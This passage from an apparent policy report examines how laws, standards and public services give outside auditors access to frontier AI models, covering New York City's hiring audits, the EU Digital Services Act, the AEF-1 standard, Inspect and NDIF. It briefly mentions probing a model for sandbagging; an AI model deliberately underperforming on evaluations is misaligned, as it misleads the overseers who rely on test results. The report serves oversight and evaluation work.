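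King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports licensing verifiers because it avoids fixing technical standards in law. That is sensible in a field where last year's best test may be useless. But a toolmaker could not show investors that the law requires its product. Each verifier could choose different methods, and the toolmaker would have to persuade developers to connect to them one at a time.

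Under the FRONTIER Act, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could let evaluators test an unreleased model without triggering the reporting duties that come with a release. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* had a similar rule.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has more experience with mandatory AI audits than any of these governments. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. They must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tool.

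In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 373 employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool does, so someone who finds no report on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

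An employer also has reasons to decide that the law doesn't apply. A published audit with poor figures could help someone sue the employer for discrimination, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on the city's enforcement of this law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints, a method poorly suited to this law because rejected candidates may not know that software screened their applications.

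The audits required little access. Their main measure is an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. An auditor can calculate this from a table of applicants and results, without access to the model. The law created paid work for auditors, but even a full set of 391 audits would have created almost no demand for access tools, because the test the law required can be done without them.

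Frontier AI laws should achieve better compliance than the New York City law because they cover a few famous companies, set clear thresholds and, in the federal bill, would impose much larger fines. A missing audit report from one of these companies would be hard to overlook. The city law's lesson about the content of audits is therefore more relevant here than its lesson about evasion. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said at the December panel that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit would measure. His members would gain from delay, but the New York City law supports his point.

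### Two duties in the Digital Services Act

Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those required by the EU's Digital Services Act. That Act is especially useful here because it puts both an audit duty and an access duty on the same companies, namely online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 37, these companies must pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Large accounting and consulting firms took most of the work. EY audited Google and Meta, for example, and KPMG audited TikTok. Holistic AI, a specialist firm, audited Wikipedia. The companies found auditors quickly because these firms already knew how to inspect a company's controls and had the staff to do it. The auditors could do much of the job by reviewing documents, holding interviews and testing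 samples, so the work did not depend on a new kind of access tool.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data that is already public on a platform. It also lets researchers vetted by a national regulator request internal data to study systemic risks, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Companies did build access systems in this case. Meta offers a searchable library of public posts that researchers can analyse in a controlled environment, and TikTok has a research API. The Act wasn't the only reason for these systems, but it gave both companies a legal reason to keep them running in Europe.

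The companies required to give access built the access systems themselves, and researchers have complained of slow approvals, restrictive terms and missing data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data too burdensome, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including creating unnecessary barriers for researchers.

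On this evidence, an audit duty mainly creates a market for auditors, while an access duty makes companies build access systems. But a company that builds a system because it has to, for people it may not want to help, has little reason to make it good, so the regulator has to check how well the system works as well as whether it exists. An access duty also doesn't by itself create an independent toolmaker, because the company can build the system itself.

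The comparison is limited because copying platform data to a controlled environment is much easier than exposing a frontier model's activations without letting anyone copy its weights. The risk of theft is also greater with models, so developers would have stronger grounds for restricting access, and a regulator would find it harder to tell a reasonable restriction from an obstructive one.

### Buying only audited models

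A government can also set conditions on what it buys. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with the strictest rules for uses such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require insurance that explicitly covers AI risks, which would give insurers another reason to ask for tests.

This is a weaker duty, because a developer can decline to sell. How much it will spend on compliance depends on the profit from the contract. A developer that expects a $20 million profit from a government contract might accept spending $3 million on an access tool, while one that expects $2 million would decline. A small agency acting alone has little influence, but several that agreed on the same conditions would have more.

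Procurement has some advantages over a general law. The buyer can specify exactly what it wants, such as a named test, an enclave with attestation, or white-box access for its own experts, and it can change those terms in the next contract. It can also require proof that the model it receives is the one that passed the test. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have barred states from imposing new audit duties but let them keep their procurement rules, so a state such as Illinois could still have refused to buy unaudited models.

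However, a buyer mainly cares about its own use. A hospital system, for example, wants to know whether a model gives wrong doses. The developer might also meet a government's conditions with a separate version of the model, leaving the one sold to everybody else untested. Contract terms can cover the virus test or a model that a company uses only internally, but an official whose job is to buy software at a good price has little reason to include such terms.

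### When the duty arrives before the auditors

One endorser of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that federal third-party evaluation would build capacity quickly. A legal duty makes future income more predictable, and auditors and investors can plan around a date in a statute. But few people can do this work now, and training more will take time.

The laws deal with a possible shortage of auditors in different ways. Illinois has a fixed date of January 2028, so developers will need someone to sign a report even if there are too few capable auditors. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier safety, but a general consultancy could perhaps meet that standard by hiring a few specialists. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so it can pick the least demanding one. According to Keith, legislators in Utah, who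 are considering mandatory audits, are worried about this conflict of interest.

Under the EU's Code, a developer that can't find qualified evaluators can go ahead without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. This avoids requiring a worthless review by unqualified evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly or offer terms that good evaluators will refuse.

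The FRONTIER Act's second tier would start a year after the government first licensed a verifier with capacity to take on a client. The licensing rules would be due 180 days after enactment, so the duty could not be expected until about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if no applicant qualified. This delay protects quality at first, but a single licence would start the one-year period for every very large developer. If the verifier had staff for one client and five companies needed it, four would be unable to comply and the verifier could charge almost any price.

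The independence rules could make the shortage worse. A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Commerce Department has not yet written. If officials counted the free computing that METR gets from developers as a conflict, METR might have to find another way to pay for its tests before it could get a licence. If they didn't count it, a developer could keep deciding how much computing its verifier gets.

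The bill would at least make the shortage visible. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what keeps others out of the market. The U.S. House version does not list access tools among the report's subjects, so a verifier with enough staff but no secure access to the models could still count as capacity.

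## Can common standards close the gap?

A licensed verifier with plenty of staff would still have to arrange access one developer at a time, with a new contract, new security rules and new software for each. Standards could remove much of this repetition. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens argued on AVERI's site that the new audit rules require security and privacy but give hardly any guidance on how to provide them.

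Hurel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. They wrote that the risks of outside access were "poorly mapped and inadequately standardised", so developers withheld access for security reasons and evaluators lacked information they needed. They proposed common terms and access tiers, shared standards for secure access, and regular revision as threats, laws and test methods change.

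### What can be standardised

A common technical interface would help toolmakers most. Suppose an evaluator's program needs the activations from one layer of a model. If each developer stores and labels activations differently, the toolmaker has to write and maintain a separate connection for each developer. If developers agreed on how a program signs in, requests activations and receives either the data or a refusal, most of the tool would work with every developer's models. In the hypothetical example of a tool's finances, a common interface saved $2 million per developer.

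Common security requirements would also reduce engineering work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests session limits, two-factor authentication, activity logs, staff vetting and terms for revoking access, drawing partly on existing guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. A toolmaker could build the technical items into a product once, provided every developer accepted the same list. But the paper warns that an assessment could become less independent if the developer has too much control over an evaluator's notes.

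The same paper divides an access contract into terms on access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. A standard contract would shorten negotiations, but it wouldn't make the software cheaper to write. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms mainly to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

A standard for test records can set their file format or their content. A shared format saves engineering work because one program can read results from many tests, and evaluators can already use Inspect this way. Rules on content mostly help readers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for example, is a standard for what developers should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, written in consultation with 23 experts. When *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with this standard, every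 report had gaps. Reports commonly lacked examples of the test material and a detailed list of the conditions under which testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without that list, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing.

Standards for auditors' competence have the least to do with engineering. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, the auditing firm BABL AI argues that an existing standard, ISAE 3000, already covers the process. The standard separates the party responsible for what is being examined from the party that commissions the check and the practitioner who carries it out. The firm says the criteria for judging an AI system are still missing.

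| What is standardised | Lowers the cost of building a tool? | Makes reports easier to compare? |
|---|---|---|
| Words for access, such as AL1 to AL3 | Slightly, by telling toolmakers which functions to supply | Yes |
| Contract terms | No, but each test costs less to arrange | Somewhat |
| Security requirements for evaluators | Yes, if developers accept the same list | No |
| Technical interfaces | Yes, more than anything else here | Somewhat |
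| Test records | Yes for file formats, no for rules on content | Yes |
| Competence of auditors | No | Somewhat, by making weak audits rarer |

Most standards work so far covers conduct and reporting. A standard technical interface would save toolmakers the most money, but it seems to have received the least attention.

### AEF-1

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. METR, whose staff contributed, describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results.

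The clauses on independence are the most specific:

- *Control (section 2.2).* The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- *Conflicts of interest (section 2.4).* The evaluator must clearly disclose any that bear on the evaluation, including a competitor's equity stake in the evaluator.
- *Employment (section 2.4, item 5).* The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

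The Forum's fullest public statement on access and disclosure is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It cites AEF-1 as an example of how to codify such conditions. The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as a developer's senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff, and to be open about their methods, the nature of their access and the terms of their work. It would let developers redact a report only temporarily, and only to protect specific interests such as security, customers' data and intellectual property.

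The letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. All three had speakers at the standard's launch, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Adoption by organisations close to the Forum shows that evaluators can work with AEF-1, but not that developers will accept it.

The behavioural scientist Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he points out that the employment question covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who is waiting for a job offer from it, could truthfully answer "no". The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

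In a real case Bak-Coleman cites, one of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. His source is the disclosures section of METR's report, so readers could learn about the talks there, but not from the checklist answer. A question about employment in the past four years and any pending offers would fix this with little burden, since evaluators would have to declare a tie but wouldn't be automatically excluded.

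The rule on control has a similar gap. It applies only to the developer under test, so a rival could control the evaluator without breaking section 2.2. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

His most serious objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The Hugging Face investigators admitted to a similar pressure, and no disclosure form removes that pressure while the developer decides who gets access.

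### How much does the auditor take on trust?

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. Readers also need to know how much to trust the result, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of what the company provides; the auditor can speak mainly about one system | The peak of current practice, and their recommended baseline for frontier AI |
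| AAL-2 | Less of what the company states; the auditor sees more non-public information and looks at risks across the company | Their near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | So little that the auditor can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

In the virus example, an auditor at AAL-1 might test the model herself but accept the developer's word that it is the version customers will get. At AAL-2, she might check that claim against internal records and interview the staff who prepared the model. To rule out deception, she would have to solve the same completeness problem that affects proofs of test results.

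The levels would create uneven demand for access tools. Developers' best current arrangements already meet AAL-1, so requiring it would mostly spread existing practice. Developers could probably reach much of AAL-2 with supervised visits and interviews. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need new technology, but a law can't sensibly require an audit that nobody can yet perform. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to try out AAL-3 methods with auditors and governments first. A published target would at least give toolmakers something to aim for.

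They also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major change to the model. This could create demand sooner, because auditors would need to monitor a product's behaviour and settings continuously, and remote tools suit that better than yearly visits.

### Official standards and industry guidance

Official bodies have avoided prescribing methods. NIST proposed a draft international standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) but left out specific methods and technical detail because the field was changing so fast. It expected to have no more influence over the final text than any other contributor. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a flexible evaluation framework covering systems from simple statistical models to AI agents, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation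 Framework* (2026).

A month earlier, NIST had started a programme that tests submitted models on unseen data with the same metrics, as reported in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). This makes scores comparable but does not give outsiders access to a developer's systems.

In Europe, CEN's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) reviews current methods for checking whether AI systems meet requirements. The EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

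In July, an international network of government testers, with ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) for outside evaluators. The network's members still have to settle some basic questions, including, according to UK AISI, what evaluators should share and how flexible a report template should be. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends stating what a test is for and which kind of user it represents. A result for ordinary users is weak evidence of what an expert attacker could do. The institute would still let evaluators withhold dangerous details and test questions that could leak into training data.

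Developers have written their own guidance through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming a developer's results, testing its safety claims with independent methods, and adding expertise the developer lacks. The Forum's members use outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to them.

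### What standards can't do

The November agreements are the best evidence that a standard doesn't make a developer open its systems. Two months after the Forum's letter called for candid one-to-one conversations with staff, OpenAI signed terms under which it chooses the employees Apollo can interview. The letter's signatories included the heads of Transluce and several other evaluation organisations, but they had no power to refuse OpenAI a licence or a sale. Standards can still make a refusal easier to see, because an agreed definition of employee-like access makes it easier to challenge a developer that claims to offer it.

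A standard adopted early may also preserve bad methods. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* finds that few existing evaluation resources come with evidence that they are usable or effective in practice. If a regulator required one of them, auditors might keep using it long after better methods appeared.

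NIST avoids this danger by staying general, but toolmakers can't build to a standard with no technical detail. A sensible compromise is to standardize the parts that change slowly, such as how an evaluator signs in, what the system logs and how it stores results, and leave the choice of tests open. Even then, a new kind of model might need new functions, so the interface would need regular revision of the kind Hurel and colleagues propose.

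CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that, for now, AI companies and their infrastructure partners write the rules. Their practices could enter public standards through the Frontier Model Forum. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommends a separate appendix for advanced general-purpose AI and refers NIST to the Forum's own reports, including the one on outside assessment. Developers have a legitimate reason to contribute, since they know a great deal about how to test their models, but they would benefit if "where appropriate" became the official rule.

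Who writes a standard affects who counts as independent. Anthropic's conditions, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), forbid evaluators to hold equity in the company they assess but do not rule out Accenture, which the Forum's letter would exclude. Evaluators have interests too, as the gaps in AEF-1 suggest, but they can also improve the terms of assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September, proposed assessments built around verifying or disproving a developer's safety claims, and Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI has that structure.

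The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public and neglect the harms that most affect people. A standard would be less likely to do this if representatives of users and likely victims sat on its committee.

### Inspecting the auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose addressing several of these problems with an inspecting body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, and its inspectors re-examine parts of selected audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its standards.

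An AI equivalent could revise its rules faster than a legislature, and final government approval would limit developers' and auditors' influence over the rules. Brundage and colleagues also propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialty endorsements, so that an expert in biological tests would not also need expertise in computer security. They would require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms in either direction, which would close one of the gaps in AEF-1.

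Inspection addresses the "lemons" problem better than a written standard does, because an inspector who repeats part of an audit can tell whether it was thorough. An auditor that expects inspectors to check some of its reports has a reason to insist on deeper access and to pay for tools that provide it.

The inspectors would themselves need access to confidential evidence. Illinois would have to pass a further law first, because it gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. Inspectors would also come from the same small pool of experts as auditors, and the threat to revoke an auditor's accreditation is weak if nobody can replace that auditor.

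The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators. A PCAOB-style body that didn't fund evaluators could find that an audit was too shallow, but someone else would have to pay for the tools to do a deeper one.

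## What have governments supplied, and how well has it worked?

The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would put public money into outside testing, as governments have done since 2023. Many evaluators now rely on one publicly funded program. Other public tools work well, but only on models that anyone can download. A plan to give researchers deeper access to closed models has produced little more than free credits.

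### Inspect

In May 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute published Inspect, software it uses for many of its own tests. The documentation, also titled *Inspect*, divides a test into three parts. A *dataset* holds the questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A *solver* puts the questions to the model. The simplest solver collects the reply, while others hold a long conversation, ask the model to criticise its own answer or let it work as an agent with tools. A *scorer* grades the result by comparing text or by asking another model to judge it. Inspect also logs every test and can run model-written code in a sandbox.

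In the virus example, this would save the evaluator weeks of programming, but it would not give her a version of the model without refusals. To test a closed model, she gives Inspect the same kind of API key that the developer's customers use, so by default she has the same access they do. She can run the same test on an open model on her own machine by changing one setting.

Inspect has spread quickly. Apollo Research had written its own test software and used it for tens of thousands of samples, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating effort, according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR and governments outside the UK also use it, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI reported that more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect by late 2024, including staff at other institutes and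 frontier developers. Outsiders have also built extensions. UK AISI lists Transluce's Docent, which searches and summarises agents' transcripts, and Anthropic's Petri, which generates test scenarios automatically.

This is good evidence that a state can build a tool that private evaluators choose over their own. The institute had an advantage over a start-up because it needed the software for its own work and didn't have to recover the cost from other users. OpenUK's *Case Study* (2024) describes the aim as shared technical infrastructure for researchers, safety organisations, governments and developers.

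Maintenance is less secure. J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, led the project from inside the institute in 2024 and has since founded Meridian Labs, which makes several of the extensions. Inspect Evals, a separate collection of more than 200 ready-made tests, depends on Arcadia Impact, a non-profit that the institute contracted to maintain it. Volunteers write many of the tests in five-week cohorts. Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 on the funding site Manifund to maintain the collection while it looked for a wider range of funders. It listed the UK institute, METR, RAND and the US government's testers among the collection's users.

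That is a milder version of what happened to OpenSSL, even though one user was a government that had paid for the work. The sum was less than a thousandth of the institute's yearly budget.

### What the institutes can test

The British government started the AI Security Institute as a taskforce in 2023 with an initial £100 million, and by 2025 the institute put its budget at about £66 million a year. That budget makes it one of the largest evaluators in the world, and unlike METR it doesn't need donations. But it has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model.

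At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet let the UK's AI Safety Institute do this. Access had improved by late 2024, when the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

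Developers can refuse to let a government test their models, but they often agree. One likely reason is that governments employ people with security clearance who know about weapons and cyberattacks, and developers can't easily hire that expertise. A university researcher who wants to study a model's political bias has much less to offer in return.

The American institute shows how easily a public tester's priorities can change. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 inside NIST, and Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of its work in January 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it industry's main point of contact with the government for voluntary testing. It was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological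 and chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Testing continued after the name change, and US testers went on to find vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. An evaluator interested in the virus example would have noticed little difference, because biological weapons mattered under both mandates. Work on fairness did worse. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had told partner researchers to drop terms such as "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" from their agreement. Britain had also moved in this direction in February 2025, when it changed its institute's name from "Safety" to "Security" and said it would not focus on bias.

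Some kinds of public supply would survive these changes better than others. If a future British government closed the institute, evaluators would still have the code for Inspect and could maintain it themselves. An agreement to test unreleased models is much more fragile, since it depends on the agency, its staff and the developer's willingness to keep cooperating.

### A public service for looking inside models

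Inspect mostly handles questions and answers. For work on a model's internals, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Northeastern University $9 million in 2024 to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NSF said the goal was to let American researchers see the internal computations of cutting-edge language models, which universities could not do at the time.

The obstacle was mainly hardware. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Just loading the model requires at least eleven data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most studies of neural networks use small models because researchers lack the computing power for large ones, according to *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract about the project.

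With NDIF, a researcher can work on the large model from a laptop. *NNsight and NDIF* sets out how the service works with NNsight, an open-source library that extends PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks:

1. The researcher writes code that states which part of the model to read and what, if anything, to change there.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code at once. It records the instructions as an "intervention graph", which keeps the design of the experiment separate from the program that runs the model.
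3. NDIF receives the graph, runs the model on its own GPUs and carries out the instructions at the right points.
4. The researcher gets back the values she asked for.

Many people can share one loaded copy of the model because each experiment is separate from the running model. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the hardware belongs to a University of Illinois supercomputing centre that NSF already supported. Researchers use the service for free.

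This is white-box access, which the evaluator in the virus example could use to develop a probe for sandbagging, but not to examine the closed model she is worried about. When the project began, Northeastern Global News (2024) cited ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of the "black boxes" that hold researchers back. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* shows only open models, including Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, though users can request others.

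A developer could in principle run the same software on its own servers for a closed model. NDIF can return full activations because its models are open, but full activations can reveal a closed model's weights, so a closed version would need either limits on what it returns or someone to review each experiment. It would also need the developer's agreement. Until such a version exists, NDIF is useful for developing methods that evaluators could later apply to closed models, and for training people to use them.

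### Toolkits and funds

Singapore instead supplied tools for companies to test their own systems. Its government launched AI Verify in 2022 and made the code public a year later. The software measures fairness, robustness and explainability, and includes a checklist about how the company manages its system. It was designed for older kinds of AI, such as a program that sorts loan applications. In 2024 the government released a second toolkit, Project Moonshot, for language models. It combines benchmarks with tools for attacking a model to find its flaws, and like Inspect it connects to closed models through their APIs.

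In 2025 a foundation set up by the Singaporean government went further and paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot gave outside testers clients with real systems and a reason to cooperate, which free software can't do. The clients were businesses that had built products on AI models, so the testers could learn about those products without special access from the model developers. That is useful for a hospital or a bank, but it doesn't improve outside testers' access to frontier models.

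The UK government's plan for the testing market at least addresses auditors' access. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, uses "assurance" to mean outside checks that a system is trustworthy. The government promised a skills framework, an AI Assurance Innovation Fund and a consortium to develop an assurance profession. The consortium will work out what information assurance firms need. It will also consider technical ways to give auditors access, or official guidelines on sharing information, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

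The fund is worth £11 million, and the UK government said applications would open in the spring. In January 2026 it also announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the fund. If the centre's money comes out of the £11 million, only £500,000 remains for everyone else, which is too little to adapt the invented tool to even one developer's systems. If the money is additional, the programme totals £21.5 million.

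In June 2026 the trade association techUK took charge of the consortium's industry group. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on qualifications, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute handle measurement and innovation. After nine months the government had mostly built institutions. That isn't unreasonable for a programme meant to create a profession, but it is too early to credit the programme with any access tools. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) says the fund is meant to support new assurance mechanisms, so an application to build an access tool could qualify.

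### The research API that became free credits

The most direct public answer to the access problem came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit. The United States was then planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics the computing power and data that only companies could afford. In their 2022 *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, Heim and Anderljung argued that computing power would not be enough, because the best models would be behind companies' APIs and researchers would need access to them.

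One proposal was for a single National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) interface to models, some running on public machines and others staying with developers who wanted to keep control. Researchers would be able to fine-tune the models, study their internals and compare several at once, and they could spend their NAIRR computing budget on models hosted elsewhere. Such research could be very cheap. Heim and Anderljung estimated that a well-known study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed under 10,000 short prompts, for which OpenAI would have charged about $24.

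They expected the hardest part to be persuading developers to participate. Some might join for their reputation or to have outsiders find flaws. To attract others, they suggested that NAIRR could pay developers, offer strong security, and expect anyone who trained a model on its machines to make that model available. They mentioned compulsory access only for high-stakes models owned by the government.

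GovAI repeated the idea a year later in *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (Thornton, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). It recommended that government immediately support a secure research API linked to NAIRR, which companies or a third party could run. The API would have tiers of trust and an outside review board, like the scheme Bucknall and Trager published later that year. GovAI listed compulsory outside audits separately, as a step for "soon".

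In *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), NTIA agrees that an API can reduce the security risks of outside access, and cites GovAI's proposal in a footnote. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), it assigns government a role in providing access "through tools that exist or must be developed". NTIA also wanted more money for NAIRR and the AI Safety Institute to support evaluations, Axios (2024) reported. But NTIA only advises on policy, and it had no budget to build an API and no authority over the companies.

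By then NAIRR had started as a pilot, in January 2024, with contributions that companies chose themselves. NSF lists up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and access to Claude's API for ten researchers working on climate change. Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits, which researchers could also spend on OpenAI's models. Meta offered to collaborate on research with Llama, whose weights it already publishes. UCR Research Computing's *KB008* (2026), a guide for researchers at the University of California, Riverside, still described model access through NAIRR as API credits in February 2026.

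Credits solve the problem of cost. At $100 a project, OpenAI's $1 million would pay for 10,000 studies like the one on GPT-3, although tests of today's agents cost far more. But credits don't let anyone see a model's activations, switch off its filters or test it before release.

NAIRR itself has done well. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), but NSF is making it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators, and that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. The centre will coordinate suppliers, train users and run a national portal. NSF does not list a research API for closed models among the centre's functions.

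Developers' reluctance is probably not the only explanation. Most NAIRR users want computing power for science, and few need to inspect someone else's model. The administration that published NTIA's recommendations also left office ten months later. But NAIRR survived the same change of government and now has a permanent home, so politics can't explain everything. Companies could supply the part that survived without giving up any control. That part also benefits universities in every state, which gives members of Congress a reason to defend it.

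| Public tool or service | Whose consent does it need? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Moonshot | Nobody's, beyond an ordinary customer account | Published; Inspect is in wide use among evaluators |
| NDIF | Nobody's, because the weights are public | In service, for open models |
| AI Verify and the Singapore pilot | The business that uses the AI system | Tests of products, not of frontier models' internals |
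| Tests by the UK and US institutes before release | The developer's, each time | Slow to begin, now common |
| Research API within NAIRR | Every participating developer's | Ordinary API credits instead |

### Running code on 58 million patients' records

Governments have more experience giving outsiders access to sensitive data. OpenSAFELY is the example closest in design to an access tool. A team at the University of Oxford built it with colleagues at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. It lets researchers study the records that English family doctors keep on about 58 million people, without seeing the records themselves.

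OpenSAFELY uses remote execution, as OpenMined's trial with Dailymotion did. A researcher writes her analysis code using dummy data and publishes it. The code then runs inside the systems of TPP and EMIS, the two companies that store the records for doctors' practices. Trained staff check the resulting tables for anything that might identify a patient before releasing them. OpenSAFELY also keeps a public log of every run.

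If a researcher published only her most striking analysis, the log would still contain a record of the others. This addresses part of the completeness problem in proofs of test results.

OpenSAFELY was also fast. The Oxford team posted its first results in May 2020, less than two months after England's first Covid lockdown began. The published version, by Williamson and colleagues in *Nature*, covered 17 million adults and nearly 11,000 deaths linked to Covid. TPP provided its data centre and technical help free because of the emergency, so the public initially paid less than the service's full running cost.

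England failed at the same task with a less careful design. In 2021 the health service announced that it would copy family doctors' records into a central database. More than a million people opted out within about a month, and the government put the plan on hold. OpenSAFELY leaves the records where they are, which seems to have made it easier for doctors and privacy campaigners to accept. This is encouraging for remote execution as a technique, because developers of closed models also object most strongly to giving out copies of them.

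But OpenSAFELY's access to patient data came from legal powers, not from its good design. In March 2020 the health secretary used existing regulations to require health bodies to share confidential patient information for purposes related to the pandemic. Those powers limited OpenSAFELY to Covid research for its first years, even though researchers could have used the same software to study cancer or diabetes just as well. The government had to issue new legal directions in 2025 before a pilot could extend its use to other conditions.

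### Secure rooms for the census

The US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers are older and much slower. The Census Bureau opened the first in Boston in 1994, and there are now more than 30, mostly at universities and regional Federal Reserve banks. Economists use them to study individual records of companies, workers and households that the Bureau is not allowed to publish.

A researcher submits a proposal, passes a background check and swears an oath of confidentiality for life. She then works in a locked room on a terminal connected to the Bureau's computers. She can't copy anything, and Bureau staff review each table before she can take it out. Breaking the oath can bring five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. Host institutions pay much of the cost of the rooms, and researchers from elsewhere may have to pay to use them.

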